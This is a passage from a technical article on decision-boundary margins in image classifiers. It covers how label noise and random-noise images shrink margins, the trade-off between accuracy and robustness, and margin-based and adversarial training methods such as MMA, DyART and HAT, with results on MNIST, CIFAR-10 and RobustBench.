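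In *Neural Expansion* (2026), the average distance grew during training but the distances in the most sensitive directions shrank. The decline is compatible with that result because DeepFool searches for those directions. But DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and part of the decline could occur because it finds nearby boundary points more easily as training continues. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with other attacks.

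### Wrong labels and noise images

An average distance can mix groups of images with very different margins. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, created such groups on purpose by corrupting 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. They did this in two ways:

- Label corruption keeps the image and gives it a randomly chosen wrong label.
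- Input corruption keeps the label and replaces the image with random noise that has the same average brightness and spread.

For each dataset and type of corruption, Theunissen and colleagues trained networks of different sizes until nearly all of the networks fitted every training image. They trained a matching set on clean data. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional. The team measured input margins separately for clean and corrupted images, using the constrained optimizer described earlier.

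| | Wrong labels | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of the corrupted images | Smaller than those of the clean images | Smaller than those of the clean images |
| Effect on the clean images' margins | Large reduction | Little or none in large networks |
| Effect on accuracy on new images | Clear reduction | Almost none on MNIST, some on CIFAR-10 |

A wrong label gives nearby images different labels, which limits their margins. Suppose two similar pictures of a 7 are 2 units apart and one is mislabelled as a 1. If the network fits both labels, the boundary has to cross the straight line between the pictures, so their margins add up to at most 2. This limit applies equally to the correctly labelled picture and the mislabelled one.

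Closeness to a training image with a different label only partly explains why label corruption shrinks margins. The distance to the nearest such image is an upper limit on the margin, and on MNIST, label corruption greatly reduced this distance for many images. But the measured margins were about ten times smaller than the limit, and in a linear fit the limit explained only 17% of their variation in the largest MNIST network and 11% in the largest CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-10, label corruption shrank the margins but barely changed most of the limits. Mouton suspects that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for photographs.

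It can't explain the small margins of the noise images at all. On MNIST, every noise image is at least 10 units from the nearest image with a different label, so there is room for a large margin. Mouton speculates that training doesn't create one because, once the network has memorized an isolated noise image, moving the boundary further away doesn't help it classify the other images. The noise images' margins in the MNIST networks were all similar, which fits this explanation, but Mouton did not test it directly.

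In small MNIST networks, the noise images also slightly reduced the margins of the clean images, even though the two groups are far apart, probably because memorizing noise takes up part of the network's capacity. The reduction disappeared in large networks.

Noise images and wrong labels both lower a network's mean margin, but they affect its accuracy differently. Suppose every clean image has a margin of 2, and we replace 20% of the images with noise images whose margin is 0.5. The mean falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, even if the network does just as well on new images. Now suppose 20% of the images have wrong labels instead, again with a margin of 0.5, and the other images' margins fall to 1. The mean is then 0.9, and the network is less accurate on new images. The mean margin can therefore mislead when we compare networks trained on different data, or networks that fit different parts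 of the same data. A mean over a small sample can also mislead, because the sample may contain too many or too few corrupted images.

When only the size of the network varied and the training data stayed the same, the mean input margin for both clean and corrupted images rose with accuracy on new images. This comparison is much simpler than PGDL, where many settings vary at once and the correlation was weak. Corrupted images are unlikely to explain the weak correlation, since the networks in each PGDL task fit nearly all of the same training images.

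Label noise is also only one of several influences. Jiang and colleagues compared three networks in 2018, and the one trained with 20% corrupted labels had slightly larger input margins than the most accurate one, the opposite of what these experiments would suggest.

Mouton repeated the measurements at the hidden layers, using linearized distances. On CIFAR-10, the normalized hidden margins grew with network size, as the input margins had. On MNIST, they shrank as the networks got larger and more accurate. Without normalization, they stayed roughly constant beyond a certain size, so normalization probably caused most of the decline. In this simple setting, the input margin was more reliable than the hidden margins.

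### How much of the input space lies near the boundary

A margin is the distance from an image to the closest point on the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead count how many random points lie very close to the boundary. A heavily folded boundary has a larger surface, so more of these points should be close to it.

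The method relies on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. If a surface has area A, the points within a small distance ε on either side of it fill a volume of about 2εA. The curvature of the surface adds further terms, but they are negligible when ε is small. For example, a flat boundary that cuts straight across a cube with sides of length 1 has an area of 1. With ε = 0.001, about 0.2% of random points in the cube lie within ε of it. If the boundary is folded so that its area triples, the share rises to about 0.6%. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, "area" means the size of the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the space. Burfitt and colleagues call it the boundary's volume.)

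They drew 100,000 random points for each measurement and used a single step of the fast gradient sign method to check whether a change of at most ε per pixel altered the prediction. When this attack misses a nearby boundary, the estimate is too low. They focused on two regions:

- Small cubes around the training images.
- Small cubes around points where the straight line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary.

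Burfitt and colleagues trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1. The dropout rate here is the probability that training temporarily switches off a given unit in the last hidden layer. The table shows approximate results for convolutional networks.

| Dataset and optimizer | Rate with least boundary near training images | Rate with best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
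| MNIST, stochastic gradient descent | Highest rate | Highest rate |
| MNIST, Adam | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.2 to 0.3 | Levels off from 0.3 |

The most accurate convolutional networks thus had little boundary near their training images. Between the classes, the amount of boundary generally increased with the dropout rate, so accurate networks don't have less boundary everywhere.

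The fully connected networks followed no consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the amount of boundary near the training images fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, and accuracy was best when the amount of boundary between the classes was largest. Burfitt and colleagues point out that the best accuracy still coincided with a turning point in one of the two measurements. This is a weak regularity, because the turning point could be in either measurement and could be a maximum or a minimum.

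The results for convolutional networks are more convincing, but dropout could affect accuracy and the boundary separately, as with weight decay in the earlier example. The networks with more dropout also trained for more epochs, so training length is another possible common cause.

Even if the relationship is real, accurate networks may still have small input margins. In the MNIST experiments, the random points could differ from the training image by up to 0.2 in every pixel, so a typical point was about 3 units away in Euclidean distance. The measurement therefore describes the boundary in an average direction rather than the most damaging one.

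### When accuracy requires a small margin

The measurements so far don't show whether a network could match today's best accuracy and still have a decision boundary far from the images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can achieve both high accuracy and a distant boundary.

Each input has a label of 1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak features. The strong feature equals the label, say, 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance.

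The average of the weak features is very informative. It still has a mean of 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, toward the opposite label. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can shift each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for inputs with label 1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 for the rest, so the classifier is now wrong about 99.9% of the time.

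A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this. Suppose it is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of these inputs, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones. Their features have the same distribution as those of the original 5%, so the classifier follows the weak features just as often, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

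A classifier that uses only the strong feature is less accurate but ignores the attack on the weak ones.

| | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy when every feature can shift by 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |
| Typical distance to the boundary, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 1 |
| Typical distance to the boundary, Euclidean | 3 | 1 |

The last row shows how much the conflict depends on the norm. Moving 10,000 features by 0.03 each is a small change in ℓ∞, but its Euclidean length is 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. In Euclidean distance, the more accurate classifier also has the larger typical margin.

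### Whether images force the conflict

The example shows that accuracy and distance can conflict, but they may not conflict on real images. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes get in several standard datasets. They found that the classes were separated by considerably more than the size of the perturbations researchers use to test robustness.

Burfitt and colleagues report similar distances, which they needed to choose the size of their cubes. In ℓ∞, the closest pair of images from different classes is about 0.22 apart in CIFAR-10, 0.32 in Fashion-MNIST and 0.74 in MNIST. The usual perturbation for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03.

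Yang and colleagues prove that separated classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are at least 0.22 apart, and a classifier gives every point the label of the nearest possible image. An image moved by less than 0.11 is still more than 0.11 from every image of another class, so its label can't change. The classifier therefore has perfect accuracy and withstands perturbations more than three times the usual size.

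The proof needs all possible images to be separated, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset, so they are not enough to prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible. In high dimensions, the classes can look much farther apart in a dataset than they are across all possible inputs. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, two random inputs differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Across 10,000 features, at least one of these differences is almost certain to exceed 4. Even among 50,000 inputs, the two classes would therefore look separated by more than 4, yet every highly accurate classifier for this problem fails under shifts of 0.06.

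A change of 8/255 per colour value hardly ever changes what a person sees in a photograph. This suggests that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, although it doesn't show how to train one. The training labels alone aren't enough to identify it, since a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image is robust around those images but does poorly on new photographs.

Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice to training methods. The networks they examined either changed their outputs too quickly around the images or generalized poorly. The theorems about gradient descent on clustered data support the idea that training can be at fault, because gradient descent finds a fragile network in that setting even though an accurate and robust one exists.

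### Comparisons across many networks

Mouton describes two surveys of ImageNet classifiers that disagree about whether more accurate networks are more robust. Su and colleagues tested 18 networks in 2018 and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack, while Rozsa and colleagues tested eight in 2016 and found that the more accurate ones were more robust. The attacks could explain the disagreement, since a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust. The choice of architectures could matter just as much, since both surveys tested so few networks.

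Theoretical work gives a reason to expect at least some positive relation between accuracy and boundary distance. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied classifiers for points on high-dimensional spheres and showed that if a classifier gets even a small share of the points wrong, most points must be close to an error. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means that the nearest error is at most about 0.10 away on average. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, raises that limit only to about 0.21. These errors lie on the sphere, where the data are, whereas ordinary adversarial perturbations usually leave the data manifold.

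*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the newest large comparison, found that choosing a robust training method lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.59 percentage points. This doesn't imply that, among networks trained in the same way, the more accurate ones have boundaries closer to the images. In PGDL, which has no comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training, the correlation between input margin and accuracy was weak but positive on average.

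The drop in clean accuracy also varies a great deal. The top-ranked network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's standard network, although the two differ in architecture as well as training.

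## Training networks for larger margins

Larger margins can accompany better generalization without causing it, because something else, such as weight decay, may affect both. A more direct test is to train networks to have larger margins. If large margins cause good generalization, these networks should be more accurate on new data than networks whose training is otherwise the same.

If training enlarges a network's margins but doesn't improve its accuracy, that is direct evidence against a causal link, at least for that kind of margin. An improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence for a link, because any training method that changes the margins also changes other things. For example, a penalty that enlarges margins also restricts how the network can fit its training data, which could improve accuracy by itself. Researchers also have to measure the margins after training to know whether they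 grew, and many report only accuracy.

The link between larger margins and robustness follows from the definition of robust accuracy. It is still unclear whether larger margins on the training images lead to larger margins on test images, and how much they reduce clean accuracy.

### Output and angular margins

The output margin is the easiest to enlarge. Ordinary training already does this, because cross-entropy, the standard loss, falls as the output margin grows. A hinge loss does it more explicitly by penalizing every output margin below a chosen target.

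Other losses use angles. In the last layer, the score for class i is (apart from a constant) ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ, where h is the last hidden representation, wᵢ is the class's weight vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. L-Softmax, which Weiyang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes training harder by multiplying the angle for the true class by a whole number m. ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues introduced in 2018 for face recognition, fixes the lengths of the vectors and adds a constant to the angle instead.

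Suppose all the weight vectors have the same length, and an image's representation is 40° from its own class's vector and 60° from another class's, so the network classifies it correctly. Under L-Softmax with m = 2, the 40° counts as 80° during training, so the true class scores lower than the other class until its angle falls below 30°. With ArcFace and an added angle of 0.5 radians (about 29°), the angle has to fall below about 31° for the true class to score higher.

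Both losses pull the representations of a class together, which helps in face recognition, where a system has to compare faces of people who weren't in its training data. But neither loss limits how much the earlier layers can amplify a small change in the input, so the input margin can stay tiny.

### A hinge loss on distances

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues applied the hinge to distances instead of scores, and at several layers at once. For an image with true class y, a rival class i and the representation h at some layer, the penalty is

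max(0, γ + (fᵢ(h) − f_y(h)) / (ε + ‖∇ₕfᵢ(h) − ∇ₕf_y(h)‖_q)).

- The fraction is the linearized distance to the boundary with a sign attached. It is negative if the true class has the higher score and positive if the network misclassifies the image.
- ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- γ is the target distance.
- The maximum with zero is the hinge, which removes the penalty once the image is at least γ from the boundary on the correct side.

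If γ is 2, a correctly classified image at a distance of 0.6 from the boundary has a penalty of 1.4. A misclassified image at the same distance has a penalty of 2.6, which is the 0.6 to the boundary plus the required 2 beyond it. For each image, the method takes either the sum or the largest of the penalties for the rival classes, then adds up the results over the layers. For CIFAR-10, it used the input, the output and three layers in between. Elsayed and colleagues also added a small amount of cross-entropy, which made training faster.

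The fraction has a gradient in its denominator, so differentiating the loss with respect to the weights would require second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by treating the denominator as a constant in each weight update and recomputing it at the next step. On MNIST the shortcut hardly changed accuracy and saved a lot of memory. Training still took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

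However, holding the denominator constant means that each update targets only the score difference. A network can also increase the distance by making the scores change more slowly, but the shortcut ignores this. Doubling every score then appears to double the distance, but the denominator also doubles when it is recomputed at the next step, so the distance is unchanged.

The targets were also very high. For CIFAR-10, γ was at least 5,000, while the average distance at the input reached only about 100, so the hinge at the input layer stayed far from zero for a typical image. The loss penalized images far from the boundary as well as those near it, which in practice made it closer to a loss on the average margin than to the loss of a support vector machine.

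### Larger margins, same accuracy

On the full training sets, the new loss didn't improve accuracy. On MNIST, cross-entropy and the margin loss both reached 99.4%, compared with 99.2% for a hinge loss on the output. On CIFAR-10, all the losses reached about 90%, and on ImageNet, cross-entropy and the margin loss both reached 78%.

Accuracy had little room to improve on MNIST but plenty on CIFAR-10, where it was 90%. On CIFAR-10, the average estimated distance from test images to the boundary, measured in the input space, was about 70 with cross-entropy and about 100 with the margin loss. This increase of roughly 40% came with no visible gain in accuracy.

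This is fairly direct evidence that larger input margins are not enough to improve generalization. It isn't conclusive, because the distances are estimated with the same linear approximation that the loss uses, and these estimates can grow without the boundary moving.

The margin loss did help when training labels were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones. At 80%, the best margin network classified 96.4% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, two of the three versions of the loss (one for each norm) beat cross-entropy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the range of noise levels. This is probably because a network that memorizes a wrong label has to place its decision boundary between similar images, which the margin loss penalizes.

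With only 68 MNIST training images, the best margin network was about 3.7 points more accurate than the cross-entropy network. With 1% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the advantage was 2.5 points. But the best norm varied between experiments. It was ℓ2 for noisy MNIST labels, ℓ∞ for the small MNIST set, and ℓ1 for the small CIFAR-10 sets. On noisy MNIST labels, the ℓ∞ version was slightly worse than cross-entropy. Picking a norm in advance might therefore give smaller gains.

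In every MNIST test, enlarging the margin at all layers worked better than enlarging it only at the input. This was true even under attacks on the input, where one would expect the input margin to matter most.

### Attacks that were too weak

Elsayed and colleagues also reported large gains in robustness. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the best margin-trained network on MNIST was 90% accurate on adversarial examples made for another network, compared with 67% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet, accuracy under a direct attack rose from 33% to 44%.

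These figures come from the fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats it in small steps, which are weak attacks by later standards. Even the baseline, an ordinary ImageNet network, kept 33% of its answers correct under the one-step attack, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A network can also resist gradient attacks because its gradients are uninformative near the images, even if the boundary is as close as before.

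Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) later wrote in *MMA Training* that methods based on a linear approximation of the input margin had not achieved strong robustness. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, called the approximation inaccurate. They also called the method computationally prohibitive because of the second derivatives, but this overlooks the shortcut. Neither team included the loss in its main comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the robustness reported for it would survive a strong attack.

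### Penalizing the Jacobian

Sokolić and colleagues had taken another approach in 2016. Their lower bound on the input margin grows as the spectral norm of the Jacobian near a training point shrinks, so they penalize large Jacobians:

penalty = average over training points of ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F.

The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, and its derivatives are easier to compute.

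The full penalty made training on MNIST ten times slower because it needs a separate gradient for every output. A faster version treats each layer's input as fixed and uses one randomly chosen output per image. This version increased training time on ImageNet by 58%.

The table gives test accuracy for convolutional and residual networks. The MNIST baseline uses weight decay, and the first CIFAR-10 network uses batch normalization both with and without the penalty.

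| Training data | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST, 50,000 images | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images, residual network | 55.69% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images with augmentation, residual network | 93.34% | 94.32% |
| ImageNet, no augmentation | 28.29% | 35.69% |
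| ImageNet, with augmentation | 46.75% | 47.51% |

Like the hinge loss, the penalty helped most when training data were scarce, but it also helped a little on the full training sets, where the hinge loss did not.

The ImageNet results show why test accuracy matters as well as the generalization gap. Without augmentation, the penalty cut the gap from 61.5 to 23.8 percentage points, but 30.3 points of that reduction came from lower training accuracy and only 7.4 from higher test accuracy.

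*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021), a survey, cites these accuracy gains as evidence that large margins help deep networks generalize. The gains are weaker evidence for this than the survey suggests, because Sokolić and colleagues report accuracy but not margins. A smaller Jacobian at the training images doesn't guarantee a larger margin, since the bound depends on the Jacobian throughout the region around each image.

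It may not carry over to new images either. In a separate experiment without the penalty, Sokolić and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths on MNIST. Deeper networks generalized better, and their largest Jacobian norm was smaller on the training images but larger on the test images.

The penalty should improve robustness because a small perturbation changes the loss by at most about the perturbation's length times the norm of the loss's gradient. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses a version of this argument to prove that the training loss plus a Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. In its experiments, which used only MNIST, smaller Jacobians improved both clean and robust generalization. Ding and colleagues, however, argue that limiting the slope only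 at the data points is too local, while limiting it everywhere is often so restrictive that it harms accuracy.

### Perturbing every layer

Wei and Ma designed a training method around their all-layer margin, which measures how much one has to disturb all the layers together to cause an error. It repeats two steps for each batch of images:

1. Start with no perturbation at any layer, then change the perturbations in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
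2. Keep those perturbations in place and update the weights to lower the loss.

In theory, the first step maximizes the loss minus λ times the squared size of the perturbations. If the result is large, a small perturbation makes the loss large, so the all-layer margin is probably small. In their experiments, Wei and Ma took only one gradient step, of size 0.01. The perturbations start at zero, where the gradient of the λ term is also zero, so the step produces a perturbation of 0.01 times the gradient of the loss. Training on it acts roughly like a penalty on the squared length of that gradient. In practice, the method closely resembles the Jacobian penalty, applied to the hidden layers.

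The table gives error rates for wide residual networks in 2019, with ordinary training first and the all-layer method second.

| Dataset and depth | Standard setting | No augmentation | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 4.15% / 3.42% | 9.59% / 6.74% | 9.43% / 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 3.82% / 3.00% | 8.28% / 6.47% | 8.17% / 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 20.12% / 19.14% | 31.94% / 26.09% | – |
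| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 18.85% / 17.78% | 30.04% / 24.67% | – |

The method cut the errors of a strong CIFAR-10 network by about a fifth, which is the best evidence so far that training for a margin can improve accuracy on ordinary, complete data. Dropout also perturbs the hidden layers, but randomly, and it didn't give the same improvement, so the direction of the perturbations seems to matter.

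Each figure is the lowest validation error during a single run, which makes both methods look better and doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The margin is the all-layer one, so the result doesn't show that the input margins grew, or that they had anything to do with the improvement.

Wei and Ma also combined their method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.1% in the shallower network and from 54.5% to 57.6% in the deeper one. They used a repeated gradient attack with ten random restarts, which is stronger than the attacks Elsayed and colleagues used but weaker than AutoAttack.

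### Adversarial training and the input margin

Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training raises the smallest input margin, which helps accuracy, but lowers the average input margin, which hurts robustness. They added a term to the loss to increase the average margin, and the resulting networks were more robust.

Adversarial training is the most common way to enlarge input margins. The standard version sets a maximum perturbation size, such as 8/255, and searches within that limit for the change to each training image that raises the loss most. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the perturbed images with their original labels.

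Ding and colleagues show that this procedure doesn't always enlarge the margin. Suppose an image's output margin is 3 − d at a distance d in the most damaging direction. The output margin reaches zero at d = 3, which is the decision boundary, and falls to −5 at d = 8. Training with a perturbation size of 8 is meant to raise the value at d = 8, and it could do so by changing the function to (4 − 2d)/3, which is −4 there. But this function reaches zero at d = 2, so the boundary has moved closer to the image.

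An update that lowers the loss enlarges the image's margin if the perturbation size equals that margin. If the perturbation is smaller than the margin, the update raises a lower bound on the margin. If it is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself can shrink.

### One perturbation size per image

Ding and colleagues therefore propose max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which sets each image's perturbation size to its current margin. This means that training lowers the loss at the point on the decision boundary nearest the image.

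Training can move the decision boundary away from an image by raising the score difference at the nearest boundary point. For example, suppose an image is at x = 0 and the score difference at each point x is θ − x², where θ is a trainable weight. With θ = 1, the boundary is at x = 1. Raising θ to 1.1 raises the score difference there from 0 to 0.1, so the network now classifies that point correctly. Points closer to the image were already classified correctly and remain so if the update is small enough. The nearest boundary point is therefore further away, in this case at x = √1.1, or about 1.05.

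In practice, the method goes through these steps for each correctly classified image:

1. Run PGD with the perturbation size stored for that image from its last visit.
2. Search along the resulting direction, by repeatedly halving an interval, for the point where the predicted class changes.
3. Store the distance to that point as the image's new perturbation size.
4. If the distance is below a cap, d_max, include the perturbed image in the loss.

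Training uses misclassified images unperturbed, since they have no margin to enlarge. Ding and colleagues also found that training only on boundary points made the loss so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Adding the loss on unperturbed images fixed this.

Ding and colleagues compared the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under standard adversarial training and MMA training. After standard adversarial training with a Euclidean perturbation size of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Standard adversarial training also pushed some margins beyond the intended 2.5. The researchers describe this as giving up on the hard images while continuing to improve the easy ones.

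The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in the ℓ∞ norm. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for changes in the output when the images are perturbed.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed size, 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
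| Fixed size, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

With a fixed perturbation size of 24/255, the network did no better than chance. This fits the theory, because a perturbation that large exceeds practically every margin at the start of training. When Ding and colleagues raised the size gradually from zero to 24/255, the network reached 58.36% accuracy on clean images. MMA training also worked with a cap of 32/255, so its main advantage in this comparison is that one doesn't have to choose the perturbation size carefully. At 8/255, MMA training was barely better than standard adversarial training and clearly worse than TRADES.

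### Following the boundary as it moves

Xu and colleagues looked at adversarial training one update at a time. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin grows. For an update to the weights,

speed = (rate at which the output margin rises at the nearest boundary point) / (slope of the output margin there).

For an ℓ∞ margin, the slope is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In the example θ − x², raising θ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output margin at the boundary by 0.1. The slope there is 2, so the formula predicts that the boundary will move by 0.05. It actually moves by about 0.049.

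They then took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, and applied a single update of adversarial training to each. In both, the boundary moved towards about 29% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, even though these images were in the batch used to compute the update. An update that reduces the average loss can therefore reduce the margins of many of the images that most need larger ones.

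Their own method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), adds a cost for each image's margin R to the usual loss:

cost = e^(−αR)/α if R is below a cutoff r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest when the margin is small. If increasing the margins of two images would require moving the boundary in opposite directions, the boundary therefore tends to move away from the image with the smaller margin. DyART computes the effect of an update with the speed formula, so it accounts for the slope at the boundary. According to Xu and colleagues, MMA training leaves out this slope.

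With the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255 (about 0.063), the preference for small margins looks surprisingly mild. If the margins are measured on the same scale as r₀, an image just inside the cutoff counts e^(−0.19), or 83%, as much as an image on the boundary, so the cutoff probably matters more than the shape of the curve.

Finding the nearest boundary point takes the most computation, because searching the exact boundary requires a linear approximation for every rival class. DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores that is never lower than the highest. This creates a single "soft" boundary, so the computation in each search step no longer depends on the number of classes. The soft boundary always lies slightly closer to the image than the real one, so its distance from the image is a lower bound on the margin, and pushing it away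 raises that bound.

DyART reduced the conflict but didn't eliminate it. On the normally trained network, the boundary approached 15.3% of the most vulnerable images, down from 29.2%.

### A second look at MMA

Xu and colleagues used several methods to train the same wide residual network architecture and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack. Two of the methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, also give more weight to vulnerable images. GAIRAT counts the attack steps needed to change the network's answer, and MAIL uses output margins, so neither measures the input margin.

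| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

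MMA does much worse here than in its original evaluation. It is less accurate than standard adversarial training on clean images and at every perturbation size in the table. The stronger attack only partly explains this, because standard adversarial training scores about 7 points higher at 8/255 than it did for Ding and colleagues. Xu and colleagues averaged the weights during training and stopped early to prevent overfitting, which probably helped standard adversarial training a lot. So MMA's original results look good partly because the baseline was weak.

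The low scores of GAIRAT and MAIL suggest that using substitutes for the input margin can reduce robustness. MAIL with TRADES is about 4 points less robust at 8/255 than TRADES alone. The two exceptions described earlier, whose output margins poorly predicted their images' input margins, were networks trained with these margin-based methods, one with MMA and the other with DyART.

DyART has the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, but it leads TRADES by only 0.4 points and standard adversarial training by 1.5, with almost the same clean accuracy as the latter. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DyART reached 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% robust accuracy, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for standard adversarial training. These gains are modest for a method that directly targets the quantity that defines robustness, and Xu and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison.

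### Margins larger than necessary

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that it increases the margin in certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires, and they argue that this excess hurts accuracy. Some other researchers consider the loss of accuracy unavoidable.

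*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives a possible explanation for why adversarial training can make a network misclassify real images. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a perturbation of fixed size can move it well into the region where another class's images lie. The network has to learn the original label for the perturbed image, so it starts to misclassify real images of the other class. Larger perturbations cause more of these crossings.

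As a remedy, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds deliberately mislabelled examples. Suppose that we want the network to keep its answer up to a distance of 8 from an image, but training has pushed the boundary out to 20 in some direction. Adding a helper example at 16 in that direction, labelled as the other class, encourages the boundary to move back to somewhere between 8 and 16. With the boundary there, the network still keeps its answer up to a distance of 8, and the other class regains some of the inputs it had lost. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT's loss as the TRADES loss with one more term.

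Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable improvement in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. If their explanation is right, a larger input margin isn't always better, even for a network meant to be robust. The margins that Ding and colleagues saw growing beyond 2.5 fit this explanation. Researchers still disagree about how to treat images close to the boundary. GAIRAT, MAIL and DyART give them more weight, whereas MMA perturbs them less.

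### Recent methods and the leaderboard

None of these methods has resolved the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that existing methods still lose over 10% in clean accuracy, with little improvement in robustness over simple baselines. It questions whether a network should always assign an image and its adversarial version to the same class, and adds dummy classes to relax this requirement. *Robust Alignment* (2026) claims gains in both clean accuracy and robustness from another modification of adversarial training.

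The best DyART network in the experiments by Xu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.69%, nearly the same as the top-ranked network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, but its robust accuracy is 63.89%, almost 10 points lower. The top-ranked network, from a 2024 scaling study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, is much larger, so the difference is weak evidence about which loss is better.

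The DyART network had also trained on images from a generative model. Without them, the same architecture reached 85.55% clean accuracy and 54.69% robust accuracy. So the extra images raised clean accuracy by about 8 points and robust accuracy by about 9, while switching from standard adversarial training to DyART had raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points.
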